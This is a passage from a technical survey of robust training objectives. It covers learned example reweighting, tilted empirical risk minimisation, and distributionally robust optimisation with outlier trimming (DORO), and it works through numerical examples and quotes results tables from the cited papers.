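Suppose a model has two parameters, the training gradients are g₁ = (1, 2) and g₂ = (−6, 1), and the validation gradient is gᵥ = (1, 1). The dot products of the training gradients with gᵥ are 1 + 2 = 3 and −6 + 1 = −5, so the weights are 1 and 0. With a step size of 0.1, the weighted step is (−0.1, −0.2), which lowers the validation loss by about 0.3. The plain average of the two training gradients is (−2.5, 1.5), and a step against it with the same step size would raise the validation loss by about 0.1.

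If g₂ were (6, 1), its dot product would be 7 and the weights would be 0.3 and 0.7. The example with the larger gradient would count for more, as a hard but correct example should. The same rule can therefore deal with rare classes. Ren and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten fours from nines, with up to 200 nines for every four. Their method used only ten balanced validation images, and its error rate rose by about two points at the most extreme ratio, while the usual remedies for imbalance did far worse.

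For label errors, they changed 40% of the CIFAR labels, either at random or all to a single "background" class. The clean set had 1,000 images for the random errors and ten per class for the background errors. Test accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Method | Random, CIFAR-10 | Random, CIFAR-100 | Background, CIFAR-10 | Background, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
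| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on the clean set | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| Learning to reweight | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

Surprisingly, the random weights came within a point of the learned weights under random errors on CIFAR-10, even though they do not depend on the data. They leave out about half of each batch and weight the rest arbitrarily. Ren and colleagues suggest that they act as a strong regulariser, which makes memorisation harder. Jiang and colleagues did not test random weights, so some of MentorNet's gain on random errors may also come from disrupting memorisation rather than from recognising wrong labels.

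The learned weights have a clearer advantage under background errors. But stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the clean images reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 55.2% on CIFAR-100, so weighting gained between 1.5 and 4 points over this baseline.

### Learning one curve from loss to weight

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) combines the two approaches. Its weighting network takes only an example's loss as input and outputs a weight, and its single hidden layer of 100 units is enough to approximate almost any curve relating the two. As in Ren and colleagues' method, a trial step is used to measure how the clean validation loss would respond, but the update changes the curve instead of setting each weight separately. The curve falls at large losses if the gradients of the examples there mostly point against the clean gradient, and rises if they mostly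 align with it.

The learned curve rose with the loss when some classes had far fewer examples than others, and fell when 40% of the labels were random, without anyone having to specify which problem the data had. Shu and colleagues argue that an explicit curve gives steadier weights than recomputing them for every batch, and that it can carry over to related tasks.

A single curve from loss to weight still gives a rare but correctly labelled image the same weight as a mislabelled one if their losses are equal. *CMW-Net* (2022), a successor, addresses this by making the curve depend on the class.

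### How clean-set methods fail

The validation loss in these methods is a plain average, so a wrong example in the clean set can have unlimited influence, just as an outlier can under ERM. Suppose the training data is the six readings from the first section, with the outlier at 10, and the clean set is a single reading. If that reading is 1.0, Ren and colleagues' rule gives the outlier no weight at θ = 2.5. If another misplaced decimal point makes the clean reading 10, the five good readings get no weight and the estimate moves to 10.

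Random errors in the clean set are easier to handle. *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting Under Label Noise?* (2021) proves that if mean absolute error is the validation loss, uniform label noise in the clean set only rescales the expected gradient for the weighting network. This is the symmetric-loss argument from the section on clipping. The argument does not cover systematic errors, and a person checking labels may well repeat the original annotators' mistakes.

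An unrepresentative clean set does similar damage. If it contains no images of a rare disease, training on correctly labelled examples of that disease does little to reduce the validation loss, and their weights may fall to zero. *Interactive Reweighting for Mitigating Label Quality Issues* (2023) notes that some methods avoid manual checking by automatically picking examples that are probably clean, but perform worse when those examples are mislabelled or miss some of the variety in the data.

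The clean set can be small, at least when the errors are simple. With background errors on CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues found that cutting the clean set to 15 images lowered accuracy by only about two points, and that using more than 100 brought no gain. With about 1,000 clean images, fine-tuning on them worked as well as learning the weights.

The weights can also become less accurate late in training. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyses very wide networks in which examples of the same class have similar gradients and examples of different classes have opposing ones. At first, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0, and they stay there while the loss on the clean set falls. Once that loss is very small, the signal that sets the weights is weaker than the approximation errors, and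 mislabelled examples can regain weight. In a test with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled examples rose only slightly and slowly above zero.

The six readings show an extreme version. With the clean reading at 1.0, suppose that training has slightly overshot to θ = 0.99. The validation gradient is now −0.01, and the outlier's gradient, −9.01, has the same sign. After rescaling, the outlier gets 96% of the weight, and a step of size 0.1 moves the estimate to 1.86. Without the rescaling, the outlier's weight would shrink with the validation gradient, and so would the jump. It therefore seems sensible to stop training, or at least to freeze the weights, once the clean-set loss levels off. (Whether any fixed set of weights keeps its effect over long training is a separate problem, covered in a later section.)

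Computing the weights also takes a lot of computation. Ren and colleagues' method needs a trial step, a pass over the validation data and a gradient taken through the trial step, which together make training take about three times as long and use more memory. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues propose a substitute that needs less computation. It compares examples by the network's internal features and avoids differentiating through the trial step.

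Finally, a rule learned on one kind of noise may not suit another. When MentorNet succeeded on CIFAR-100, the classes were new but the labels had the same type of random error. A mentor that has learned to separate correct labels (a loss of 0.5 in the earlier calculation) from random errors (3.1) might set its boundary near 1.8 and accept nearly all systematic errors, whose loss was 0.9. The checked examples should therefore come from the data set that needs weighting, or at least from the same annotation process.

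### Weighting by held-out examples in language models

Work on learned weights has largely moved to language models. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit of ten methods for selecting, mixing or weighting training data. It doesn't include MentorNet, and its only method for weighting individual examples uses their current losses. Researchers still use trusted reference sets, but with more accurate or less compute-intensive ways of measuring how much each example helps.

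Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, avoid differentiating through training altogether. They start from a consequence of Bayes' rule: training on an example helps with a held-out set to the extent that training on the held-out set would help with the example. They then replace the second kind of training with prompting, since a language model can pick up patterns from examples in its prompt. The score of a training example is

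score = loss on its answer − loss on the same answer with similar held-out examples in the prompt.

Suppose two answers both have a loss of 2.0, so a rule based on loss alone would treat them the same. With three good examples in the prompt, the loss on one falls to 1.4 and the loss on the other rises to 2.1, giving scores of 0.6 and −0.1. A hard but correct answer can score high, but an arbitrary error should score low because good examples do not make it more predictable.

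Within each batch, the method rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes a weight of 0 and the highest a weight of 1. With a third example scoring 0.25, the weights would be 1, 0.5 and 0. The lowest-scoring example gets a weight of 0 even if the whole batch is clean.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and took held-out examples from a corrected version of it. GPT-4o judged the weighted model's answer closer to the reference answer than the ordinarily fine-tuned model's in 71% to 83% of comparisons. Closeness to a reference can reflect style as well as correctness, so a second test, on school mathematics problems with deliberately corrupted reasoning, is more relevant to contamination. In that test, weighted training on the corrupted data performed nearly as well as training on the original data.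 The method added about 1.5% to training time. An older method that trains a separate model on the held-out set added about 10% and gave answers of similar quality.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use the more compute-intensive approach and look further ahead than Ren and colleagues. Every example starts with a weight of 1. After a long segment of training, typically 5% to 10% of a full run, they compute how the loss on a small target set would have changed if each example had counted for slightly more or less, and adjust the weights accordingly. Looking only one step ahead gave much worse results, which they suggest may partly explain why earlier studies of weighting were disappointing.

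They tested this on reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They trained on 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a public site for comparing language models. The target set was 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding with expert or verified labels. On separate test data, weighting lowered the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Giving both answers equal probability yields a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than chance. Much of the gain from weighting may come from favouring relevant examples rather than avoiding wrong ones, since a low weight means only that an example doesn't help with the target.

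To test contamination more directly, Driss and colleagues added 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The weights of the flagged examples drifted downwards during training, and in almost all the mixtures weighting offset the damage from these examples.

A formula that computes each example's weight from a numerical representation of its text did about as well as a separate weight for every example. Driss and colleagues learned the formula with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, and it also improved models of up to 7 billion, including on training data the formula had not seen. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) also trains a network that can predict weights for new data. *Less is More* (2026) learns fewer weights by setting one for each source, such as Wikipedia or GitHub.

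Overfitting to the reference set remains a problem even when it contains thousands of examples. When Driss and colleagues used 3,000 expert comparisons as the target for the full Arena data, the first few adjustments lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it. Choosing when to stop therefore requires a further set of clean examples, and they used 100. They also compared ways to use a limited supply of good labels. For every supply size they tried, they got the lowest test loss by reserving 250 comparisons to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data.

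## Tilting the average with one parameter

Tilting computes the weights from the current losses with a fixed one-parameter formula, whereas learning them takes a second network, a set of verified examples, or both. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) proposed tilting both to reduce the influence of outliers and to improve results on rare groups. Exponential averages of this kind were already common in statistics and information theory but were little used in machine learning.

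### The objective and its weights

Tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM) minimises

R(t; θ) = (1/t) · ln[(1/n) · (e^(tℓ₁) + e^(tℓ₂) + … + e^(tℓₙ))].

The formula turns each loss ℓ into e^(tℓ) and averages the results. It then takes the logarithm and divides by t, which returns the average to the scale of a loss. By the chain rule, the weight of example i in the gradient is

wᵢ = ∂R/∂ℓᵢ = e^(tℓᵢ) / (e^(tℓ₁) + e^(tℓ₂) + … + e^(tℓₙ)).

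The gradient is therefore a weighted average of the examples' gradients. If t is negative, an example whose loss is 1/|t| higher than another's gets 37% (1/e) as much weight. At t = −2, each extra 0.5 of loss reduces the relative weight by this factor.

The tilt t can take any value except 0, and R approaches the average loss as t approaches 0. For t close to 0, R is roughly the average loss plus t/2 times the variance of the losses, so minimizing R with a slightly negative t allows a few large losses in exchange for smaller ones elsewhere. R approaches the smallest loss as t falls towards minus infinity, and the largest as t rises towards infinity. The next section covers positive tilts, which give a softened form of the min-max objective and increase the influence of outliers in contaminated data.

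### The six readings under a tilt

For the six readings 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10, we set t = −2 and start at the mean, 2.5. The good readings get weights of about 0.10, 0.14, 0.19, 0.25 and 0.33, and the outlier gets a weight below 10⁻²⁴. The reweighted mean is 1.06. Recomputing the weights at 1.06 gives a mean of 1.002, and the next round gives 1.000.

If gradient descent starts at 10, the good readings have weights below 10⁻³³, so the estimate stays at 10, as it did under loss clipping. The table shows where gradient descent ends for several tilts when the steps are small enough.

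| Tilt t | Estimate from a start at 2.5 | Estimate from a start at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.37 | 5.37 |
| 0 (plain average) | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| −0.01 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| −0.1 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| −2 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

A mild tilt of −0.1 removes nearly all the bias and works from either starting point. The stronger tilt removes the rest but creates a second minimum at the outlier. The objective is much lower at 1.0 than at 10 (0.10 against 0.90), but gradient descent cannot cross the hump between them. Because the weights always add up to 1, there is no flat region like the one loss clipping produced between 3.2 and 8, and any start below about 5.6 leads to 1.0.

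With squared error and a negative tilt, minimising R is the same as maximising the sum of e^(−|t|(x−θ)²/2) over the readings x. Each term is a bell-shaped bump of width 1/√|t| centred on one reading, and the best θ is where the sum of the bumps is highest. At t = −0.1 the width is 3.2, and the outlier's bump merges into the side of the main peak. At t = −2 the width is 0.7, and the outlier has its own peak. As t falls further, every reading gets its own peak, and in the limit a fit to the outlier scores as well as a fit to any good reading.

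For other losses, a negative tilt approximately minimises the share of examples with large losses. If the smallest possible loss is 0, an inequality that Li and colleagues proved in their longer paper of 2023 becomes, for negative t,

share of examples with a loss of at least a ≤ (1 − e^(tR)) / (1 − e^(ta)).

At θ = 1.0 and t = −2, the tilted average gives an upper bound of 21% on the share of readings with a loss of 1 or more. The true share is one in six, or about 17%. The corresponding bound from the plain average is the average divided by a, which is 6.76 here and therefore uninformative, since a share can't exceed 1.

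### Convexity and smoothness

The second minimum appears because a negative tilt can destroy convexity. The curvature of R is the weighted average of the examples' curvatures plus t times the weighted variance of their gradients. For the six readings this comes to

1 + t · (weighted variance of the readings).

With a positive tilt, the second term can only add curvature, so convex losses give a convex objective. The term subtracts curvature when the tilt is negative. Where the outlier and the good readings have similar total weight, their variance is about 20, which is enough to make the curvature negative even at t = −0.1.

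Li and colleagues deal with this by starting at t = 0 and lowering t gradually during training. In the example, training that starts at 10 then moves first towards 2.5 and from there to 1.0. They observed that the solutions changed continuously as t decreased, but they have not proved that this always happens.

Large positive tilts keep the objective convex but make it less smooth. Near the estimate of 5.37, the variance is about 21, so at t = 2 the curvature is about 43, compared with 1 for the plain average. Gradient descent therefore needs steps about 43 times smaller. For strongly convex losses, Li and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks at each step by a factor of 1 − β/(C₁ + C₂t), where β, C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t. Negative tilts do not require smaller steps, because they never raise the maximum curvature.

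### How the scale of the loss changes the tilt

Only the product tℓ enters the weights. If every loss is multiplied by c, t must be divided by c to keep the same weights, so a value such as t = −2 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the loss.

The effect of a given t depends on the scale of the losses. Converting the six readings from metres to centimetres makes the squared errors 10,000 times larger, so t = −2 acts as t = −20,000 did in metres. If the estimate starts at the mean, 250 cm, practically all the weight goes to the nearest reading, 120 cm, and the estimate moves there and stays. In kilometres, the losses would be so small that the same tilt would give the plain average. Even dropping the ½ from ½(x−θ)² doubles the effective tilt.

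Cross-entropy has no units, and tilting it weights each example by a power of p, the probability the model assigns to the example's label. Since ℓ = −ln p, the weight e^(tℓ) equals p^(−t), so at t = −2 the weights are proportional to p². In the earlier calculation with 40% wrong labels, correct labels had p = 0.6. If the errors are random, wrong labels have p = 0.044 and together receive about 0.4% of the total weight. If the wrong labels in each class all name the same other class, they have p = 0.4 and receive 23%.

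This also makes TERM closely related to generalised cross-entropy (GCE), whose weights are proportional to p^q. For t = −q, the quantity (1/t)·e^(tℓ) differs from the GCE loss, (1 − p^q)/q, only by a constant. Taking the logarithm of the average does not change which model is best, so the two objectives have the same minimisers on a whole data set. In practice, TERM allows stronger tilts than GCE, which stops at q = 1. TERM also rescales its weights, so a new network that gives every label a low probability still takes full-sized steps, whereas training with GCE starts slowly.

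### Training in batches and on streams

The denominator of the weights is a sum over the whole data set, which is too much to recompute at every step. Li and colleagues instead keep a running estimate. In simplified notation, let M be the estimated average of e^(tℓ) over all the data. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch and compute its losses and gradients.
2. Average e^(tℓ) over the batch to get M_B.
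3. Replace M with (1−λ)M + λM_B, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Give each example in the batch the weight e^(tℓ)/M.
5. Take a step against the average of the weighted gradients.

The running estimate M can reduce the weight of an entire batch. Suppose t = −2, λ = 0.2 and M = 0.5, and every loss in a batch is 3. Then e^(tℓ) is 0.0025, M falls to 0.40, and each example gets a weight of about 0.006. Dividing by the batch's own average of e^(tℓ) would give each example a weight of 1, however high the shared loss was.

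Li and colleagues' convergence proofs use two independent batches per step, one to update M and one to compute the gradients, but a single batch worked about as well in practice. Their worst-case bounds for positive tilts grow exponentially with t times the range of the losses. They saw no such growth in experiments, where TERM needed at most twice as many iterations as the plain average.

In *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025) consider data that arrives one example at a time. If the formula for R covers only the current example, the logarithm cancels the exponential and the tilt disappears. They therefore drop the logarithm and minimise (1/t)·e^(tℓ), which gives each example the weight e^(tℓ). This amounts to fixing M at 1. The running estimate also avoids this problem, and Li and colleagues' convergence proofs assume batches of one,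 so the advantage of the online version is that it is simpler.

In a regression test of the online version, 90% of the points followed one line and 10% followed a parallel line four units higher. A plain least-squares fit would on average sit 0.4 units too high. With t = −0.5, the online version settled close to the correct line, while ordinary training oscillated. An outlier four units away has a squared error of 16 and therefore a weight of e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The drawback is that the step size depends on the losses. If training started four units from the correct line, a good example would get the same weight, and learning would almost stop.

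The second test was a classification task in which the goal was to find the outliers. A tilt of −0.2 reduced false alarms but missed about half of the outliers, while a tilt of 0.2 found more of them and raised more false alarms. Yıldırım and colleagues call the negative tilt for regression "tuning-free", but in the classification test they used learning rates two to four times higher for the negative tilt than for ordinary training, so some of the difference may come from step size. They offer no convergence theory, and both tests used small synthetic problems.

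### What the experiments found

The main experiments date from 2020. In the first, Li and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the biological activity of 4,085 chemical compounds from 411 features. They replaced a share of the training targets with random values centred on 5. The table gives the root-mean-square error on clean test data.

| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
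| Plain average (ERM) | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Absolute error | 1.15 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Huber's loss, threshold 1 | 1.16 | 1.78 | 4.74 |
| Consistent robust regression | 1.10 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| TERM, t = −2 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Plain average, wrong targets removed | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

At 20% noise, any robust method is much better than the plain average, and the choice among them matters little. At 40%, TERM recovers 98% of the lost accuracy and Huber's loss only about 60%. This is probably because distant targets exert a constant pull under Huber's loss, which adds up when many errors lie on the same side, whereas under a negative tilt their pull fades to nothing. Li and colleagues tuned neither Huber's threshold nor t to each noise level. They kept t at −2 for all their experiments with noisy data because the error had changed by only 0.08 on average across the tilts they first tried.

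A second test resembles the misplaced decimal point. In samples of 100 houses or shellfish, they multiplied the features of 5% of the examples by 100 and their targets by 10,000. On the housing data, the test error rose from 0.77 to 239 with the plain average and from 0.76 to 163 with Huber's loss, but stayed at 0.75 with TERM. As with the extreme inputs in Menon and colleagues' experiment, capping the slope is not enough when the features are far too large.

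For classification they used CIFAR-10 with random label errors and the MentorNet set-up described earlier, with an Inception network. The tilt moved linearly from 0 to −2 during training. Test accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (ERM) | 77.5 | 71.9 | 28.4 |
| Self-paced learning | 78.4 | 73.3 | 27.2 |
| MentorNet PD (no clean labels) | 79.8 | 73.1 | 31.2 |
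| GCE | 80.5 | 75.0 | 43.3 |
| MentorNet DD (5,000 clean labels) | 80.0 | 76.3 | 46.1 |
| TERM | 79.5 | 76.8 | 45.5 |
| Plain average, wrong labels removed | 82.8 | 82.0 | 79.2 |

TERM's best result here is matching MentorNet DD without clean labels. It beats GCE by about two points at the higher noise levels but trails it by a point at 20%. The two objectives are closely related, so the differences probably come from the stronger tilt, the gradual schedule and the rescaled weights. The baseline is also weak. It reaches 28.4% at 80% noise, where Jiang and colleagues had reached 42% with ordinary training of a small Inception network.

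At 80% noise, TERM recovers only about a third of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, compared with 83% in the regression test. The linear model in that test has 411 features and cannot memorise thousands of random targets. A network can memorise wrong labels, and once it does, the loss on those examples falls and their weights rise again.

The tilt can also apply to groups of examples. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators for CIFAR-10, of whom 20 were always right and 80 chose labels at random. They averaged the losses of each annotator's labels and tilted those averages with t = −2. Accuracy was 82.5%, as good as training on the 20 reliable annotators alone and better than the 77.7% that an earlier two-pass method had reported. An average over many labels is a much steadier signal than one loss, and a reliable annotator's hard examples keep their weight. This requires a record of who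 labelled what. (Tilting within groups and between them at the same time is possible too, and the next section covers it.)

### Outliers that agree with one another

All these errors were random. Li and colleagues warn that negative tilts can fit the outliers instead of the good data if the outliers are adversarial or structured. In their synthetic regression tests, a tilt of t = −2 fit the outliers at both 40% and 80% contamination, although it had worked with 80% random errors.

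The picture of bumps explains why. Random errors are spread out, so their bumps never form a high pile, but the bumps of errors that agree do. Suppose that four readings of exactly 10 accompany the five good ones. At t = −2 the objective is still lower at 1.0 than at 10. At t = −30 the bumps are narrower, so those of the five slightly different good readings overlap less, while those of the four identical readings still overlap completely. The objective is then lower at 10, even though the good readings are in the majority. Making the tilt more negative is therefore the wrong response to outliers that form a tight cluster. An attacker can exploit this by inserting many near-identical examples, and a systematic labelling mistake can cause the same problem.

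### Guarantees for losses without an upper limit

*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi et al., 2025) gives the most complete theory of negative tilts so far. It bounds the gap between the tilted loss on n training examples and the expected loss on new, clean examples. The loss ℓ can be arbitrarily large, but for some a between 0 and 1, the average of ℓ^(1+a) must be at most a constant κ^(1+a) for every model under consideration. The main theorem also assumes a finite set of possible models and a minimum sample size.

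Part of the gap is bias, because a negative tilt understates the average loss. This bias is at most |t|^a · κ^(1+a). For it to vanish on clean data, t has to approach 0 as the sample grows. If |t| shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(1+a)), the whole gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−a/(1+a)). For a = 1, where the average squared loss is finite, both rates are 1/√n. If t is instead fixed at −2, still with a = 1 and with κ = 1, the bound on the bias alone is 2, twice the largest average loss that the assumption allows.

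On contaminated data, a tilt too close to 0 gives little protection. A short calculation for Huber's mixture, (1−ε)P + εQ, shows how much a tilt provides. Whatever Q is, the clean part contributes at least a fraction 1−ε of what the average of e^(tℓ) would be without contamination. For any fixed model and negative t, it follows that

tilted loss on the mixture ≤ tilted loss on clean data + ln[1/(1−ε)] / |t|.

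With one bad reading in six and t = −2, the last term is 0.09, however far away the bad reading is. At θ = 1.0, the reading at 10 raises the tilted loss from 0.01 to 0.10 and the plain average from 0.01 to 6.76. The inequality compares objective values for a fixed model, so training can still settle at a bad minimum.

Aminian and colleagues prove a more general bound that allows any training distribution and grows in proportion to its distance from the clean one. They point out that no such bound exists for the plain average when losses are unlimited. However, their bound requires the condition on ℓ^(1+a) to hold for the contaminated data too, and it grows exponentially with |t| times the size of the losses. More extreme outliers therefore weaken the guarantee, even though they get less weight in training.

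The bound becomes infinite as t approaches either 0 or negative infinity, so it is lowest at some tilt in between. In logistic regression on 1,000 examples with added Gaussian outliers, the best tilt on a grid ranged from −0.53 to −3.86, depending on the share of outliers. At a 35% share, it cut the expected loss on clean data from 0.30 to 0.16. With outliers from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, the plain average already had a loss of 0.03 or less, so tilting could gain little. These figures are averages of three runs. Aminian and colleagues leave networks with more parameters than training examples to future work.

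## When the worst case matters too: min-max objectives

Clipping, trimming and negative tilts all reduce the influence of the examples with the largest losses. This is a mistake if those examples are correct and similar ones will appear when the model is used. Min-max objectives instead minimise the worst loss over single examples, groups or whole distributions.

A model can have a low average error rate and still do badly on a small group. If it gets 40% of cases wrong in a group that makes up 2% of the data, the group adds only 0.8 percentage points to the overall error rate. But the mix of cases can change after training, and if the same group makes up 30% of cases in deployment, it adds 12 points. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, call such a change a subpopulation shift and aim for a model that does well on every group, whatever the mix.

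Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, point out a parallel with a 1989 economic model by Gilboa and Schmeidler. In that model, a decision-maker who finds several probability distributions plausible judges each option by its expected utility under the worst of them, as if an adversary picked the distribution after the decision.

### Four kinds of worst case

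The simplest min-max objective is the max-loss, which is the largest loss on any single example:

max over i of ℓᵢ(θ).

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) works with distributions instead. Group DRO minimises the highest average loss of any group,

max over groups g of [average of ℓᵢ(θ) over the examples in g],

and requires a group label, such as the hospital or the language, for every training example. Without group labels, one can consider every distribution Q within a distance ρ of the training distribution P and minimise

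max over Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of [expected loss under Q].

This is DRO over a divergence ball, where the divergence D measures how much two distributions differ. On a training set, Q amounts to a set of weights qᵢ that add up to 1. A common choice for D is the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (nqᵢ − 1)². As long as the worst-case weights all stay positive, the objective is then

average loss + √(2ρ · variance of the losses).

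Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst α fraction of the losses. It is also a form of DRO in which no example may have more than 1/α times its usual weight. A group that makes up 10% of the data can't have a higher average loss than the worst 10% of all examples. CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore an upper limit on the average loss of every group of at least that size, and minimising it doesn't require knowing what the groups are. Zhai and colleagues prove that the χ² ball of radius ½(1/α − 1)² gives a looser upper limit.

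Training code usually computes CVaR as

min over η of [η + (1/α) · average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0)].

At the best η, a fraction α of the examples have losses above η, and only those examples affect the gradient. Since max(ℓ − η, 0) equals ℓ − min(ℓ, η), CVaR minimises the part of each loss that clipping at η would remove.

### Two kinds of robustness that conflict

For the six readings 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10 with squared error, minimising CVaR gives these estimates:

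| α | Readings that count at the solution | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (max-loss) | 0.8 and 10, which tie | 5.40 |
| 1/3 | 0.8, 10 | 5.40 |
| 1/2 | 0.8, 0.9, 10 | 3.90 |
| 2/3 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 10 | 3.18 |
| 5/6 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 10 | 2.76 |
| 1 (plain average) | All six | 2.50 |

Every row includes the bad reading, and lowering α removes only good readings. The χ² ball also increases the bad reading's weight. With ρ = 0.5, the radius that covers every group with at least half of the data, that weight is 54% at θ = 1.0, compared with 17% under ERM.

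Group labels do not prevent this. Suppose that one sensor produced the readings 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and another produced 1.1, 1.2 and 10. Group DRO gives 4.1, the mean of the second sensor's readings. At 4.1, the second sensor's average loss (8.7) is still larger than the first's (5.1), so the first sensor has no influence on the result.

If the reading at 10 is correct, however, the max-loss estimate of 5.4 is defensible. It is within 4.6 of every reading, whereas the plain average misses one reading by 7.5.

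Trimming assumes that some of the training data is wrong and that the test data will be clean. DRO assumes that the training examples are right but that the test distribution will differ. DRO therefore raises the weights of high-loss examples, while trimming lowers them.

A ball around the contaminated data can be large enough to contain the clean distribution and still not deal with both problems. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas examine a published method of this kind, outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO. When there is no shift to guard against and no known limit on the spread of the clean data, the practical version of the method reduces to CVaR with α = 1 − ε, which discards the examples with the smallest losses. For the six readings, this gives an estimate of 2.76, which is worse than doing nothing. They conclude that the method suits outliers in the test data better than outliers in the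 training data.

### Positive tilt as a penalised worst case

A positive tilt is a softer form of DRO. For t > 0, Li and colleagues show that the tilted loss from the previous section equals

R(t; θ) = max over weights q of [Σqᵢℓᵢ − (1/t) · Σqᵢ ln(nqᵢ)].

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the weights from equal weights. It is 0 when all the weights are equal and ln n when a single example has all the weight. A penalty that grows as the weights become more unequal replaces the ball with a fixed radius, and a larger t makes this penalty smaller.

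The maximising weights are the tilted weights, which one can write as qᵢ = e^(tℓᵢ)/(n·e^(tR)). Then ln(nqᵢ) = t(ℓᵢ − R), and the expression in brackets becomes

Σqᵢℓᵢ − Σqᵢ(ℓᵢ − R) = R.

The same algebra works for negative t, except that the weights now minimise:

R(t; θ) = min over weights q of [Σqᵢℓᵢ + (1/|t|) · Σqᵢ ln(nqᵢ)].

A positive tilt thus scores the model under an unfavourable reweighting of the data, and a negative tilt scores it under a favourable one.

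The soft version can work better than the hard maximum. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on data from 23 vehicle sensors and tilted the sensors' average losses with t = 0.1. Accuracy on the worst 10% of sensors rose from 42% to 71%, while average accuracy stayed at 85%. In another, a model learned to fit new sine waves from a few points, using 5,000 training tasks. A tilt of 2 gave an error of 4.29 on the worst 10% of test tasks, compared with 4.85 for minimising the largest task loss directly and 5.16 for ordinary training. The tilt also gave the lowest mean error. Li and colleagues suggest that the hard maximum did worse because it is difficult to optimise over so many tasks. Neither experiment added contaminated examples, so both tested positive tilts under favourable conditions.

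### How outliers destabilise DRO

Ordinary data sets can contain enough outliers to make DRO perform poorly. Zhai and colleagues trained small networks on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. They measured accuracy on four overlapping groups, defined by race (white or other) and by sex. CVaR and χ²-DRO were both less accurate than ERM, on average and for the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their training and test losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was not the cause.

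To test whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues trained a model with ERM and removed the 200 training examples with the largest losses. They did this five times, with a fresh model each time, removing 1,000 of the 5,049 examples in total. Both forms of DRO then became accurate and stable. Next, they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. This barely affected ERM, but DRO became inaccurate and unstable again.

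The flipped labels are the stronger evidence because they are known to be wrong, whereas many of the 1,000 removed examples may have been accurate. ERM predicted the outcome correctly for only about 69% of the people in the test set, so a large loss often meant only that someone had not behaved as the model expected. The distinction makes little difference to DRO, which gives extra weight to unpredictable outcomes and wrong labels alike. With 20% of the labels flipped, wrong labels alone could make up the worst fifth of the data.

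### Dropping the top losses before applying DRO

Zhai and colleagues' remedy is distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), which combines trimming with DRO. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of n examples and compute their losses.
2. Drop the εn examples with the largest losses, rounding εn down.
3. Compute the DRO objective, such as CVaR, on the remaining examples.
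4. Take a gradient step to reduce it.

With a batch of 200, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, step 2 drops the 10 examples with the largest losses, and CVaR averages the 19 largest losses among the remaining 190. The model therefore trains on the examples ranked 11th to 29th by loss. This assumes that contaminated examples have even larger losses than hard ones.

For the six readings in one batch, with ε = 1/6 and α = 1/5, DORO minimises the second-largest loss. Starting at 2.5, it drops the reading at 10 and moves to 1.0, midway between 0.8 and 1.2. Starting anywhere above 5.4, it drops the reading at 0.8 and settles at 5.45, midway between 0.9 and 10. The max-loss solution of 5.4 lies on the boundary between these two outcomes, so training with a min-max objective first and adding the filter later would be a bad idea.

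Besides COMPAS, Zhai and colleagues used two large data sets with 16 overlapping groups each. In CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of faces, the task is to recognise blond hair. In CivilComments, which has 269,038 training comments from the internet, the task is to recognise toxic ones. Accuracy on the worst group, in per cent, was:

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
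| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| χ²-DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

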